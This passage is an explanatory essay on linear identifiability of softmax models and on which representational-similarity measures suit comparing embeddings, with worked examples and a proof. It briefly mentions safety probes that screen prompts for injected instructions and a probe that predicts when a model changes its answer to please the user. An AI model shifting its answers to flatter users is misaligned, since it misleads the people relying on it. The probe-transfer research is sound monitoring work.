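# When two models predict alike, do they represent alike? Identifiability as a criterion for representational similarity

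## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network that labels images or predicts the next word of a text first turns each input into a list of numbers, its internal representation of that input, and then turns that list into a probability for every possible answer. Two networks can produce nearly the same probabilities from quite differently arranged numbers. Identifiability theory, the part of statistics that studies which features of a model can be determined from its observable behaviour, offers a rule for deciding which differences between representations matter.

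Suppose an engineer trains the same image classifier twice on the same pictures, starting from different random weights, and the two networks give most images the same label. The engineer has also built a linear probe for the first network, meaning a linear classifier that reads a concept from the network's representations. This probe detects whether a picture shows an indoor scene, which is not one of the network's own labels. Will the probe work on the second network?

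Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes to study what each layer of a network contributes. Researchers now use them on language models too. For example, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that uses activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B to sort true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Moving a probe between models can be useful in practice. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, consider operators who screen prompts for safety violations and injected instructions. A new model normally needs new probes, and training them requires labelled examples, which the operator may have deleted or an outside vendor may hold.

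The old probe is unlikely to work if it is plugged in unchanged. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained autoencoders on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with five random seeds. An autoencoder has an encoder that turns an image into a vector and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it. A decoder's mean squared error was 1.94 with its own encoder and 86.74 with an encoder from another run. Much of this mismatch came from differences in how the vectors were oriented, since the angles between them hardly changed from run to run. Decoders trained to rebuild each image from its angles to a fixed set of reference images had an error of only 5.39 after the same swap.

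Alpman and Altun corrected for differences in orientation by fitting a rotation between two language models on 600 unlabelled sentences before moving a probe from one to the other. They tested 30 ordered pairs drawn from six models. On tasks about the prompt itself, such as spotting unsafe requests, their simplest probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance score of a probe trained on the target model. Predicting whether the target model would change its answer to please the user was harder. The score of one common type of probe fell from 0.82 to 0.62 on this task, where 0.5 is chance, partly because the models do not change their answers on the same questions.

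So the engineer has some reason to hope for a translation between the two networks, but would like to know when one has to exist. The theory is clearest for the last layer, and stating it requires a few definitions.

### Embeddings, unembeddings and the softmax

The embedding f(x) is the m-dimensional vector a model computes for input x just before its output layer. The model also has an m-dimensional vector g(y), called the unembedding, for each of its k labels. A label y is a possible output, such as a class or a next token (a word or piece of a word). The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the score, or logit, of label y. The softmax function turns the k logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials.

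Suppose a classifier has three labels and two-dimensional representations, and that for some photograph it computes f(x) = (2, 1).

| Label | Unembedding g(y) | Logit f(x)·g(y) | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.727 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.268 |
| ship | (−1, −1) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The exponentials add up to 10.16, and dividing each one by that total gives the probabilities in the last column. Adding 5 to all three logits would multiply every exponential by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by centring the unembeddings so that they sum to zero. The logits then sum to zero too, as they do in the table.

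Written for any input and label, the model family is

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all k labels y′. In other words, p(y|x) is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). These conditional probabilities, taken over all inputs and labels, make up the model distribution.

The formula looks restrictive, but f and g can themselves be networks of any depth. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed how many familiar systems fit it:

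- In an autoregressive language model such as GPT-2, x is the text so far and y is the next token. The network up to its last hidden layer is f, and g is a lookup table with one vector per token.
- BERT-style models fill in blanks. Here x is a text with some tokens masked out and y is a missing token. When several tokens are missing BERT predicts each one separately, so for the whole set the formula holds only approximately.
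- In a supervised classifier, f is everything before the final layer, and g(y) is the column of final-layer weights that belongs to class y. A bias term causes no trouble: append a constant 1 to f(x) and the bias to g(y).
- Contrastive predictive coding trains a network to pick the true continuation of its input from a set of candidates, for example the right patch of an image from among patches of other images. The candidates change from batch to batch, so the sum in Z(x) runs over a changing set.

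The word-embedding method Word2Vec falls outside the family, because it applies a further nonlinear function to the score.

Nielsen and colleagues can compare two models only if both have the same k labels and the same m. The models may differ in depth and architecture, so a convolutional network and a transformer can be compared at their last layers if those layers are equally wide.

### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

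The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input it is the expected log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities:

KL(p‖p′) = Σ p(y|x) · log [p(y|x) / p′(y|x)], summed over the labels y.

Averaging this over inputs gives the divergence between the two models. It is zero only when their distributions agree on all inputs that occur, and swapping the models generally changes its value.

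Suppose the engineer's second network gives the same photograph probabilities of 0.80 for cat, 0.19 for dog and 0.01 for ship. With natural logarithms, the three terms are −0.070, 0.092 and −0.003, and the KL divergence is 0.019. A large relative disagreement about an improbable label has little effect on this total. The second network assigns ship twice the probability that the first does, but the ship term is small because it is weighted by the first network's probability of 0.005.

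KL divergence is a natural place to start because networks in this family train on a loss very close to it. That loss, cross-entropy, is the average of −log p′(y|x) over inputs and their labels. If the labels come from the first model's distribution, the KL divergence equals the second model's cross-entropy minus the first model's own. For the photograph, that is 0.630 − 0.611 = 0.019. The first model's cross-entropy does not depend on the second model, so lowering the second model's expected cross-entropy on these labels also lowers the KL divergence. The same is true of ordinary training, with the true distribution of the data in place of the first model's.

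### Similar outputs and similar representations

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes functional similarity, which compares outputs, from representational similarity, which compares internal activations. Outputs can be compared directly because each entry means the same thing in both networks, such as the probability of "cat". The coordinates of an embedding have no such shared meaning, so a measure of representational similarity has to ignore some rearrangements of them, which makes it unsuitable for outputs. For example, a measure that ignores the order of the coordinates will score two classifiers as identical when one is certain of "cat" and the other is certain of "dog".

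If two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. But similar outputs can come from dissimilar representations. Outputs may also be similar only because the test inputs are easy, and Klabunde and colleagues warn that agreement on one set of inputs may not carry over to unusual ones.

Even the outputs of retrained networks agree less than their accuracy suggests. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-32, a mid-sized image classifier, five times on CIFAR-10. Each run was right on about 92% of the test images, but any two runs gave different labels to about 8% of them. Starting every run from the same weights reduced the disagreement to about 6%. On graphics processors, about 4% remained even when the runs also shared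 the order of their training data, because the hardware is not fully deterministic. So the engineer's two networks will be close in distribution but not equal.

### Identifiability

A statistical model is identifiable when different parameter values always produce different distributions of the data, so that unlimited data would determine the parameters. The simplest unidentifiable model has one parameter too many. Suppose that measurements follow a normal distribution whose mean is a + b. The values a = 1, b = 2 and a = −7, b = 10 give the same distribution, so no number of measurements can distinguish them, though the sum is easy to estimate.

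*Problematic Posteriors*, a chapter in the guide to the statistical software Stan, reports a fit of this model. The estimate of a + b was about 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.10, but the middle 90% of the sampled values for one of the two parameters ran from about −2,300 to 6,000. It therefore makes sense to ask whether two such fits agree on a + b, but not whether they agree on a. The chapter lists the softmax as another case, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the output.

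Neural networks have this problem on a large scale. Roeder and colleagues give the example of swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections. The parameters change, but the network computes the same function. Comparing two networks weight by weight therefore doesn't work. Roeder and colleagues instead studied the functions f and g, and asked how different two models' embeddings and unembeddings can be if the models have the same distribution.

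Two models that make the same predictions can still have somewhat different representations. In the example with the three labels, we can double the first coordinate of every embedding and halve the first coordinate of every unembedding. The photograph now has the embedding (4, 1), and the unembeddings are (0.5, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.5, −1). The logits are still 2, 1 and −3, because the output depends only on the dot products, much as the data depend only on the sum a + b. A probe that answers "indoors" whenever the first coordinate is above 3 would change its answer for this photograph, although the model's predictions stay the same. Halving the probe's weight on that coordinate restores all its original answers.

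*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of the word "identifiability". Statistical identifiability means that training the model again produces the same representation, up to some simple transformation. Structural identifiability also requires the representation to match the hidden factors that generated the data. The engineer needs only the statistical kind, because two networks can share a representation, and therefore a probe, whether or not their coordinates correspond to anything in the world.

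### Two questions and an order of work

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) use identifiability to decide which differences between representations should count. Under their criterion, a similarity measure should ignore exactly those changes that leave the model distribution unchanged. This choice suits some purposes better than others. Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings in which each axis has its own useful meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright", and even a rotation destroys those meanings. The criterion suits an engineer well, since a linear probe can compensate for a change like the doubling above once the change is known.

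The other question is whether models with nearly equal distributions must have nearly equal representations. The classical theorems cover only exact equality, which two separately trained networks almost never reach. The 2025 paper shows that the answer depends on how one measures the difference between the distributions.

A person with two trained models to compare would work in this order:

1. Check that the models share their labels and their embedding dimension, and establish which changes to f and g leave the predictions alone. For this family they are invertible linear maps, under a mild condition.
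2. Choose a similarity score that ignores those changes, and compute it for both models on the same inputs.
3. Measure how far apart the two distributions are, without taking a small KL divergence as proof of anything about the embeddings, since very different embeddings can produce one.
4. Use a distance built from log-probabilities instead, because some of these do come with a guarantee.
5. If a KL figure is all there is, find out how small the models' smallest probabilities are, and see whether the resulting bound is tight enough to be of use.
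6. Test the conclusion on the networks themselves. For the engineer this means fitting the linear map, moving the probe across and counting its mistakes on pictures with known answers.

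## Step one: find the changes that leave the predictions unchanged

Doubling one coordinate of the embeddings and halving it in the unembeddings, as in the earlier example, is one case of a general rule. Take any invertible m × m matrix B. Multiply every embedding by B and every unembedding by B⁻ᵀ, the transpose of B's inverse. The logits stay the same, because

(B f(x)) · (B⁻ᵀ g(y)) = f(x)ᵀ Bᵀ B⁻ᵀ g(y) = f(x)·g(y).

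Another change that leaves the predictions the same affects only the unembeddings. Adding one vector v to every g(y) adds the same amount, f(x)·v, to every logit for the input x, and the softmax cancels it. Centring the unembeddings removes this freedom.

Adding a constant vector c to every embedding generally changes the predictions, because it raises the logit of each label y by c·g(y), which depends on the label. A classifier with a bias term can cancel this shift by lowering each label's bias by c·g(y).

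The smallest GPT-2 has embeddings with 768 coordinates, so B and v together contain 768² + 768 numbers, or about 590,000. Almost any choice of these numbers leaves the predictions unchanged.

### What happens to the angles

We now give the three-label classifier a second photograph. Photograph a has the embedding (2, 1), as before, and photograph b has (1, −2). If we multiply the embeddings by B = diag(2, ½), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, we must multiply the unembeddings by diag(½, 2) to keep the predictions unchanged.

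| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| f(a) | (2, 1) | (4, 0.5) |
| f(b) | (1, −2) | (2, −1) |
| g(cat) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| g(dog) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| g(ship) | (−1, −1) | (−0.5, −2) |
| Logits of a | 2, 1, −3 | 2, 1, −3 |
| Logits of b | 1, −2, 1 | 1, −2, 1 |
| Cosine between f(a) and f(b) | 0 | 0.83 |

All the logits for both photographs stay the same, and therefore so do all the probabilities. But the angle between the two photographs' embeddings shrinks from 90 degrees to about 34. (The dot product of the new embeddings is 7.5 and the product of their lengths is 9.01, so their cosine is 0.83.) The embeddings were also equally long before, and afterwards the embedding of a is 1.8 times as long as that of b.

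People often use the cosine between two embeddings to judge whether a model treats two inputs as similar, but two softmax models could make the same predictions with quite different angles between their embeddings. Training may still make some angles more likely than others, since the autoencoders of Moschella and colleagues kept nearly the same angles from run to run.

These changes preserve linear structure. After the change, a linear probe with weight vector B⁻ᵀw gives the same scores that w gave before. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for probes trained from scratch. If two models' embeddings differ by an invertible matrix, linear classifiers fitted to each by maximum likelihood make the same predictions, provided the best fit is unique.

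This stops being true if the fitting procedure favours classifiers that use few coordinates, because a matrix can spread one useful coordinate over many. Lachapelle and colleagues simulated a task in which only 5% of the coordinates mattered. With very few training examples, a penalty favouring such classifiers gave better predictions on the original coordinates than on mixed ones. The difference faded as the number of examples grew.

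Even a rotation makes a representation unsuitable for some uses. *ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a causal discovery method that tests individual coordinates for statistical independence.

### The diversity condition and the theorem

Other changes can also leave the predictions unchanged. Suppose the classifier's embeddings had a third coordinate, and every unembedding had a zero there. One network might store the photograph's brightness in that coordinate, and another might store the square of the brightness. Their predictions would be identical, but in general no matrix would turn one set of embeddings into the other.

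The diversity condition excludes idle coordinates like this one. Pick any label y₀ as a pivot, and call g(y) − g(y₀) the shifted unembedding of y. A model is diverse if

- its embeddings f(x), taken over all inputs, span the m-dimensional space, and
- its shifted unembeddings, taken over all labels, span that space as well.

Vectors span a space when no smaller subspace contains them all. In three dimensions, this means they do not all lie in one plane through the origin. The choice of pivot does not matter, because the differences from one label determine the differences between all pairs.

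In their 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues use a slightly stricter condition, which also measures the embeddings relative to a pivot input. A classifier that handles its bias by appending a constant 1 to every embedding can never meet this condition, because the difference between any two embeddings is zero in that coordinate. Their 2026 paper drops this requirement, and the proof below doesn't depend on it.

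The linear identifiability theorem, as Nielsen and colleagues state it in 2026, compares two models (f, g) and (f′, g′) that have the same labels and the same m. The first model must be diverse. The two model distributions are then equal, for all inputs and labels, if and only if there is an invertible matrix A such that

f(x) = A f′(x) and g(y) − g(y₀) = A⁻ᵀ (g′(y) − g′(y₀))

for all x and y. Two models with this relation are linearly equivalent. The identifiability class of a model is the set of all models with the same distribution. For a diverse model, and with m held fixed, the theorem implies that this class contains exactly the models that one can reach by the two free changes.

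### The proof

The calculation with B has already shown that linearly equivalent models have equal distributions. The other direction takes five steps.

1. **Take log-ratios.** The log-probability of a label is f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x), and Z(x) is the same for every label. Subtracting the pivot's log-probability therefore removes it: log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). The models have equal distributions, so the left-hand side is the same for both, and f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)). This step relies on the softmax form and on exact equality.
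2. **Stack m equations.** Choose m labels whose shifted unembeddings in the first model are linearly independent, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix L. Such labels exist because the shifted unembeddings span the space, which is half of the diversity condition. Let L′ hold the second model's shifted unembeddings for the same labels. The m equations become Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x).
3. **Invert L.** This gives f(x) = A f′(x) with A = L⁻ᵀ L′ᵀ. The matrices L and L′ contain only unembeddings, which do not depend on the input, so the same A works for every x.
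4. **Show that A is invertible.** Choose m inputs whose embeddings in the first model are linearly independent. They exist because the embeddings span the space, which is the other half of the diversity condition. Put these embeddings into the columns of a matrix N, and the second model's embeddings of the same inputs into N′. Then N = A N′. The rank of a product is never higher than the rank of either factor, and N has rank m, so A and N′ have rank m too.
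5. **Relate the unembeddings.** Substituting A f′(x) for f(x) in the equation from step 1 gives f′(x)·Aᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)). Step 4 showed that the second model's embeddings also span the space, and two vectors that have the same dot product with every member of a spanning set are equal. Hence Aᵀ(g(y) − g(y₀)) = g′(y) − g′(y₀), and multiplying by A⁻ᵀ completes the proof.

We can apply this to the example, with ship as the pivot and the "before" columns as the first model. The shifted unembeddings for cat and dog are (2, 1) and (1, 2) in the first model, and (1, 2) and (0.5, 4) in the second. The formula in step 3 then gives A = diag(½, 2), which maps the second model's embeddings (4, 0.5) and (2, −1) to the first model's (2, 1) and (1, −2).

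So if two diverse models had equal distributions, the engineer could compute the map from their unembeddings alone, without running any images. Nielsen and colleagues also prove that every pivot and every suitable set of m labels gives the same A. This provides a quick test, because the distributions cannot be equal if two sets of labels give clearly different matrices.

Many classifiers have a bias term. If we keep it separate from the embedding, the equations in step 2 gain a constant, and the result becomes f(x) = A f′(x) + c. The engineer should then fit a map that includes the offset c.

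### How to check diversity

The first check is whether the model has enough labels. A model with k labels has k − 1 shifted unembeddings, not counting the pivot's, which is zero. As Roeder and colleagues note, these can span m dimensions only if k is at least m + 1. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so it needs at least 769 tokens, and it has about 50,000.

A classifier with 10 classes and embeddings of width 512 falls far short of the required count. Its nine shifted unembeddings span at most nine dimensions, so the embeddings can change in at least 503 directions without affecting any prediction. The engineer's "indoors" probe may well depend on those directions, in which case even equal predictions would not guarantee that the probe transfers to the other model. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) work out what two such models must still have in common, which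 a later section covers.

Having enough labels does not guarantee diversity, since the unembeddings could still lie in a smaller subspace. Roeder and colleagues argue that this is unlikely in a neural network, because random initial weights have zero probability of producing an exact linear dependence. Training could still bring the vectors close to one, so it is worth measuring:

1. Subtract the mean unembedding from every unembedding and arrange the results as the rows of a k × m matrix. These vectors span the same space as the shifted unembeddings.
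2. Compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the vectors extend in each of m perpendicular directions.
3. Count the singular values that are clearly larger than rounding error. This count is the rank, and it has to equal m.
4. Repeat the calculation for the embeddings of a sample of at least m inputs, this time without subtracting the mean.

The smallest singular value of L matters as well as its rank, because step 3 of the proof inverts L. If that value is 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the log-ratios can become an error of 1 in the embedding.

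However, models in the same identifiability class can have unembeddings with different singular values. In the example, the smallest singular value of L is 1 before the change and 0.66 after it, though the predictions are the same. The embeddings grow in the directions where the unembeddings shrink.

The centred logits avoid this problem. They form a matrix with one row per input and one column per label. This matrix has rank m exactly when the embeddings of those inputs and the shifted unembeddings both span the space, so computing the rank checks both halves of the condition. For the two photographs, the rows are (2, 1, −3) and (1, −2, 1), and the matrix has singular values of 3.87 and 2.24. Its rank is therefore 2, as it should be, and neither of the free changes affects these numbers. The 2026 paper by Nielsen and colleagues uses a closely related measure, the m-th largest eigenvalue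 of the logits' covariance matrix, in one of its guarantees.

### Where the theorem comes from

The theorem grew out of nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover hidden variables from observations that mix them in an unknown nonlinear way. Khemakhem and colleagues write that researchers long considered this hopeless, because too many sets of hidden variables could explain the same data. From 2016, Hyvärinen and others showed that the problem can be solved if one also observes another variable that influences the hidden ones.

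*ICE-BeeM* extended this work to models in which p(x|y), the probability of an input x given y, is proportional to exp(−f(x)·g(y)). The normaliser differs for each y, so subtracting a pivot leaves a constant, and two models with equal distributions have embeddings that agree up to a matrix and a shift. The theorem requires m + 1 values of y whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. It also requires f to be differentiable with a full-rank matrix of derivatives, so it applies only to continuous inputs and not to text.

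Khemakhem and colleagues also showed how to restrict the possible changes further. If the coordinates of f are never negative and the embeddings fill the whole non-negative region, most matrices are ruled out because they would move some embeddings outside that region. Apart from the shift, the only changes left are reordering and rescaling the coordinates.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma released their theorem in the same year and published it in 2021. Their models normalise over labels, and their proof needs no derivatives, so the result covers language models. They assumed that L and L′ are both invertible. This makes A invertible without any condition on the embeddings, but it means checking both models. Later versions of the theorem require diversity in only one model.

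Lachapelle and colleagues (2023) proved a version for networks that perform many tasks with one shared f and separate output weights for each task. The m independent weight vectors may come from different tasks, which could help a network of width 512 with only ten classes per task. Each task supplies at most nine independent shifted unembeddings, so 57 tasks could be enough to span the space, but two models would then need equal distributions on all 57.

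### Exactly equal, on all inputs

All of these theorems require exactly equal distributions, so two classifiers that only choose the same top label for every image don't meet the requirement. Step 1 compares ratios of probabilities, and the m labels in step 2 may include some to which both models give almost no probability.

The models' distributions must also be equal on every input of interest, because the first three steps of the proof deal with one input at a time. If the engineer's networks had equal distributions only on indoor photographs, the theorem would establish f(x) = A f′(x) only for those photographs.

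Two separately trained networks would make exactly the same predictions if both could express the true distribution of the data and both found the best possible fit. Marconato and colleagues give reasons to doubt this for language models. A fixed m limits which distributions a model can express. The softmax also gives every token a positive probability, while some sequences never occur in real text. Experiments, starting with those of Roeder and colleagues, have to determine how close the embeddings of separately trained networks come to a linear relation in practice.

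The engineer's second network shows that a small difference in predictions can accompany a substantial difference in embeddings. It gave photograph a probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, at a KL divergence of 0.019 from the first network. Its log-ratios against ship are 4.38 for cat and 2.94 for dog, compared with 5 and 4 in the first network. Suppose both networks have the same unembeddings, so A is the identity matrix and equal distributions would mean equal embeddings. Solving the equations in step 2 then gives the second network an embedding of (1.94, 0.50) for this photograph, compared with (2, 1) in the first network, so the second coordinate is half as large.

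## Step two: choose a similarity measure that ignores those changes

A typical measure of representational similarity takes the embeddings of the same inputs in two networks and returns one number. For some popular measures, that number changes when we stretch one network's embeddings and adjust its unembeddings to match, even though the network's predictions stay the same. Identifiability gives a reason to prefer measures that ignore such changes, but the reason depends on an assumption about what makes a representation good.

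### The argument for the criterion

In their 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues start from a principle of Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021). Their argument has three premises:

1. A similarity measure should ignore any operation that does not alter the quality of a representation.
2. The quality of a last-layer representation is the model distribution that it produces.
3. For diverse models of a fixed width, the operations that preserve the model distribution are invertible linear maps of the embeddings, with the matching inverse transpose for the unembeddings, and a common shift of the unembeddings.

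It follows that a similarity measure should ignore those operations.

Only premise 1 comes from Bansal and colleagues, who added that "it is not always clear what these operations are". Premise 2 is a choice that specifies these operations, and premise 3 is the linear identifiability theorem.

Nielsen and colleagues want a measure to ignore these operations and no others. The three premises establish only that it should ignore these operations. A measure that returned 1 for every pair of models would meet that requirement and be useless. To conclude that a measure should ignore no other operations, we need a further premise, that the measure should respond to every change that alters the quality.

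Most of the disagreement is about premise 2. One could also judge a representation by how well it supports new tasks, or by how it behaves in further training. Networks with the same distribution can differ in both respects.

### Four common measures

The three-label classifier can show how the common measures behave. We call the stretched version from step one the "wide" network. Halving the first coordinate of the original embeddings and doubling the second, with the matching change to the unembeddings, gives a "tall" network. With two more photographs, c and d, the embeddings are:

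| Photograph | Wide network | Tall network | Logits in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (4, 0.5) | (1, 2) | 2, 1, −3 |
| b | (2, −1) | (0.5, −4) | 1, −2, 1 |
| c | (−4, −0.5) | (−1, −2) | −2, −1, 3 |
| d | (−2, 1) | (−0.5, 4) | −1, 2, −1 |

The two networks make identical predictions, so a measure that meets the criterion must give them a perfect score. Each measure below compares a matrix X of one network's embeddings with a matrix Y of the other's, with one row per input. The columns of both matrices must have mean zero, as they already do here.

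Mean canonical correlation (mCCA) comes from canonical correlation analysis, or CCA. This method finds a weighted sum of X's coordinates and a weighted sum of Y's coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds the best pair that is uncorrelated with the pairs already found, and continues until it has m pairs. The mCCA is the average of the m correlations. In practice one computes the covariance matrices Σ_XX and Σ_YY and the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XY, and averages the singular values of

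Σ_XX^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_YY^(−1/2).

The two outer factors whiten the embeddings, giving every direction the same variance and so removing any stretch. Each coordinate of the wide network is a fixed multiple of the same coordinate in the tall one, so both correlations are 1 and the mCCA is 1.

Whitening also magnifies directions in which the embeddings hardly vary, and these may contain mostly noise. A variant called SVCCA therefore drops the directions with the least variance before applying CCA. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that SVCCA ignores a linear map only if the map does not change which directions are kept. If we keep enough directions to explain 90% of the variance, the wide network keeps only its first coordinate and the tall network only its second. These two coordinates are uncorrelated, so SVCCA gives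 a score of 0 to two networks with identical predictions.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares relations between inputs. For each network, take the dot product between the centred embeddings of every pair of inputs. This gives two n × n tables for n inputs, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between them when we treat each table as one long vector, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. An equivalent formula is

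CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For the wide and tall networks, YᵀX has 10 in both diagonal entries, while XᵀX and YᵀY have 40 and 2.5 in opposite orders. The CKA is therefore 200/1,606, or 0.12. With a more extreme stretch it would come as close to 0 as we like. If we whiten both sets of embeddings first, CKA becomes the average of the squared canonical correlations, so whitening accounts for the whole difference between the two approaches.

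Orthogonal Procrustes, which Schönemann described in 1966, finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings one set of embeddings, Y, closest to another, X. If we scale X and Y so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖² is 2 minus twice the sum of the singular values of YᵀX. This value is 0 for a perfect match and at most 2. For the wide and tall networks, it is 1.06.

A mutual nearest-neighbour score depends only on which inputs lie close together. To compute it, we list each input's nearest few neighbours in each network, find the share that appears on both lists, and average that share over the inputs. In the wide network, the nearest neighbours are a with b and c with d. In the tall network, they are a with d and b with c. With one neighbour per list, the score is 0. A hybrid called CKNNA computes CKA using only pairs of inputs that are neighbours in both networks. *RL's Razor*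 (2025) gives a formula for it.

| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores every invertible linear map | Wide against tall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mCCA | yes | yes | yes | 1 (perfect) |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | 0.12 (perfect is 1) |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | yes | yes, after normalising | no | 1.06 (perfect is 0) |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | yes | yes | no | 0 (perfect is 1) |

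Nearest-neighbour scores also ignore nonlinear distortions that leave the lists of neighbours unchanged. Huh and colleagues (2024) used such a score to argue that large models are converging, a claim examined in a later section.

All four measures ignore a constant vector added to every embedding, if we compute the neighbours from ordinary distances. Such a shift generally changes the predictions, so a measure should not ignore it under the strict criterion. In their 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues therefore also use a version of CCA that skips centring and uses raw averages of products instead of covariances.

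### The case for letting scale count

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure should ignore rotations and uniform scaling but not other linear maps. They give three reasons.

One is that gradient descent does not treat all linear versions of a representation alike. Even in a linear model, it learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching the inputs changes what it learns early on. But if the initial weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, rotating the inputs leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged.

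For example, suppose we freeze the embeddings in the wide and tall networks and take one gradient step on the unembeddings, using photograph a with the label "cat". The step adds a positive multiple of f(a) to g(cat), which changes the cat score of photograph b in proportion to f(a)·f(b). This dot product is 7.5 in the wide network and −7.5 in the tall one. The step therefore makes "cat" more likely for photograph b in the wide network and less likely in the tall one, although the two networks started with identical predictions.

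Another reason is that scale seems to carry information. Kornblith and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-10 test images along the two directions of greatest variance in a network's intermediate layer, and found a similar picture in a second network trained from a different initialisation. Distances between images depend mainly on these directions, so they are similar across networks too. Such distances are also useful for tasks like style transfer, which relies on distances between a network's activations to repaint one picture in the manner of another. A measure that ignores all linear maps gives the same score whether two networks agree only in their directions of greatest variance or only in those of least variance.

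The remaining reason is a theorem about sample size. Suppose a measure ignores every invertible linear map and is computed only from the embeddings of n inputs. If the width is at least n, and the n embeddings are linearly independent in each network, then some invertible matrix turns one network's embeddings into the other's exactly, so the measure can't distinguish them, whatever the networks have learned. Kornblith and colleagues note that some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has examples, so even the whole training set would be too small.

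The problem fades gradually as n grows. For two unrelated sets of random vectors, the squared canonical correlations average about m/(n − 1). At m = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2, this average is 0.77 with 1,000 inputs and 0.08 with 10,000. The mCCA is higher, because a correlation between 0 and 1 is larger than its square. Anyone who reports an mCCA should therefore use many times more inputs than coordinates, and recompute the score after shuffling one network's inputs to see what score chance alone produces.

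### Replies to Kornblith

The sample-size theorem is a smaller problem at the last layer than in the middle of a convolutional network. Inputs need no labels here, and for a language model they are plentiful. The theorem also assumes that the measure uses only the embeddings. A measure that gets the map between two networks from their unembeddings doesn't have to fit it to the embeddings, so it can detect a difference with a single input. The dissimilarity d_rep, defined below, works this way.

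The point about training is correct, but Premise 2 concerns what a network computes now, not what it would become under further training. If the engineer planned to fine-tune both classifiers, the difference between a wide and a tall network would matter, and CKA would be the better measure. The difference would not matter for moving a linear probe, because changing the probe's weights can undo any invertible map.

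In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues called the choice of measure an open question and said they wanted a measure of dissimilarity and a distance between distributions that they could prove something about. In 2026, they added that measures ignoring linear maps suit the study of linear properties, such as whether a linear probe can read a concept. They left open whether similar theorems hold for CKA or Procrustes.

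Another approach still uses angles and distances but doesn't compute them directly from the raw coordinates. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) observe in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that a language model's distribution does not determine an inner product, the rule that turns two vectors into lengths and angles. The usual dot product is therefore only one of many options. They choose an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal, and estimate it from the inverse of the unembeddings' covariance matrix.

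The matching inner product for embeddings uses the covariance matrix itself. With centred unembeddings, it equals the dot product of two inputs' logits divided by the number of labels. Under the ordinary dot product, the embeddings of photographs a and b have a cosine of 0.83 in the wide network and −0.83 in the tall one. Their logits are (2, 1, −3) and (1, −2, 1) in both networks, so the matching inner product gives a cosine of −0.33 in each.

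One compromise is to apply CKA, Procrustes or nearest neighbours to the centred logits instead of the embeddings. The result still depends on which directions are large, as Kornblith and colleagues want, and it ignores every change that preserves the predictions. However, the dot product of the logits gives every label equal weight. Weighting common tokens more heavily would also meet the criterion and could give different angles.

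### Why embeddings and unembeddings belong together

Of the four common measures, only mCCA gave the wide and tall networks a perfect score. But mCCA also ignores changes that alter the predictions, so it fails the other half of the criterion. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) construct two examples of this.

In one of them, a model has five labels and two-dimensional representations. Its unembeddings point in five directions, and its embeddings form five clusters in the same directions. A second model has the same embeddings turned 45 degrees anticlockwise and the same unembeddings turned 45 degrees clockwise. A rotation is an invertible linear map, so the mCCA is 1 for both the embeddings and the unembeddings. But because the two rotations go in opposite directions, the models disagree badly. Inputs that the first model assigns to label 1 go to label 2 in the second model, and inputs that the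 first assigns to label 2 go to label 3.

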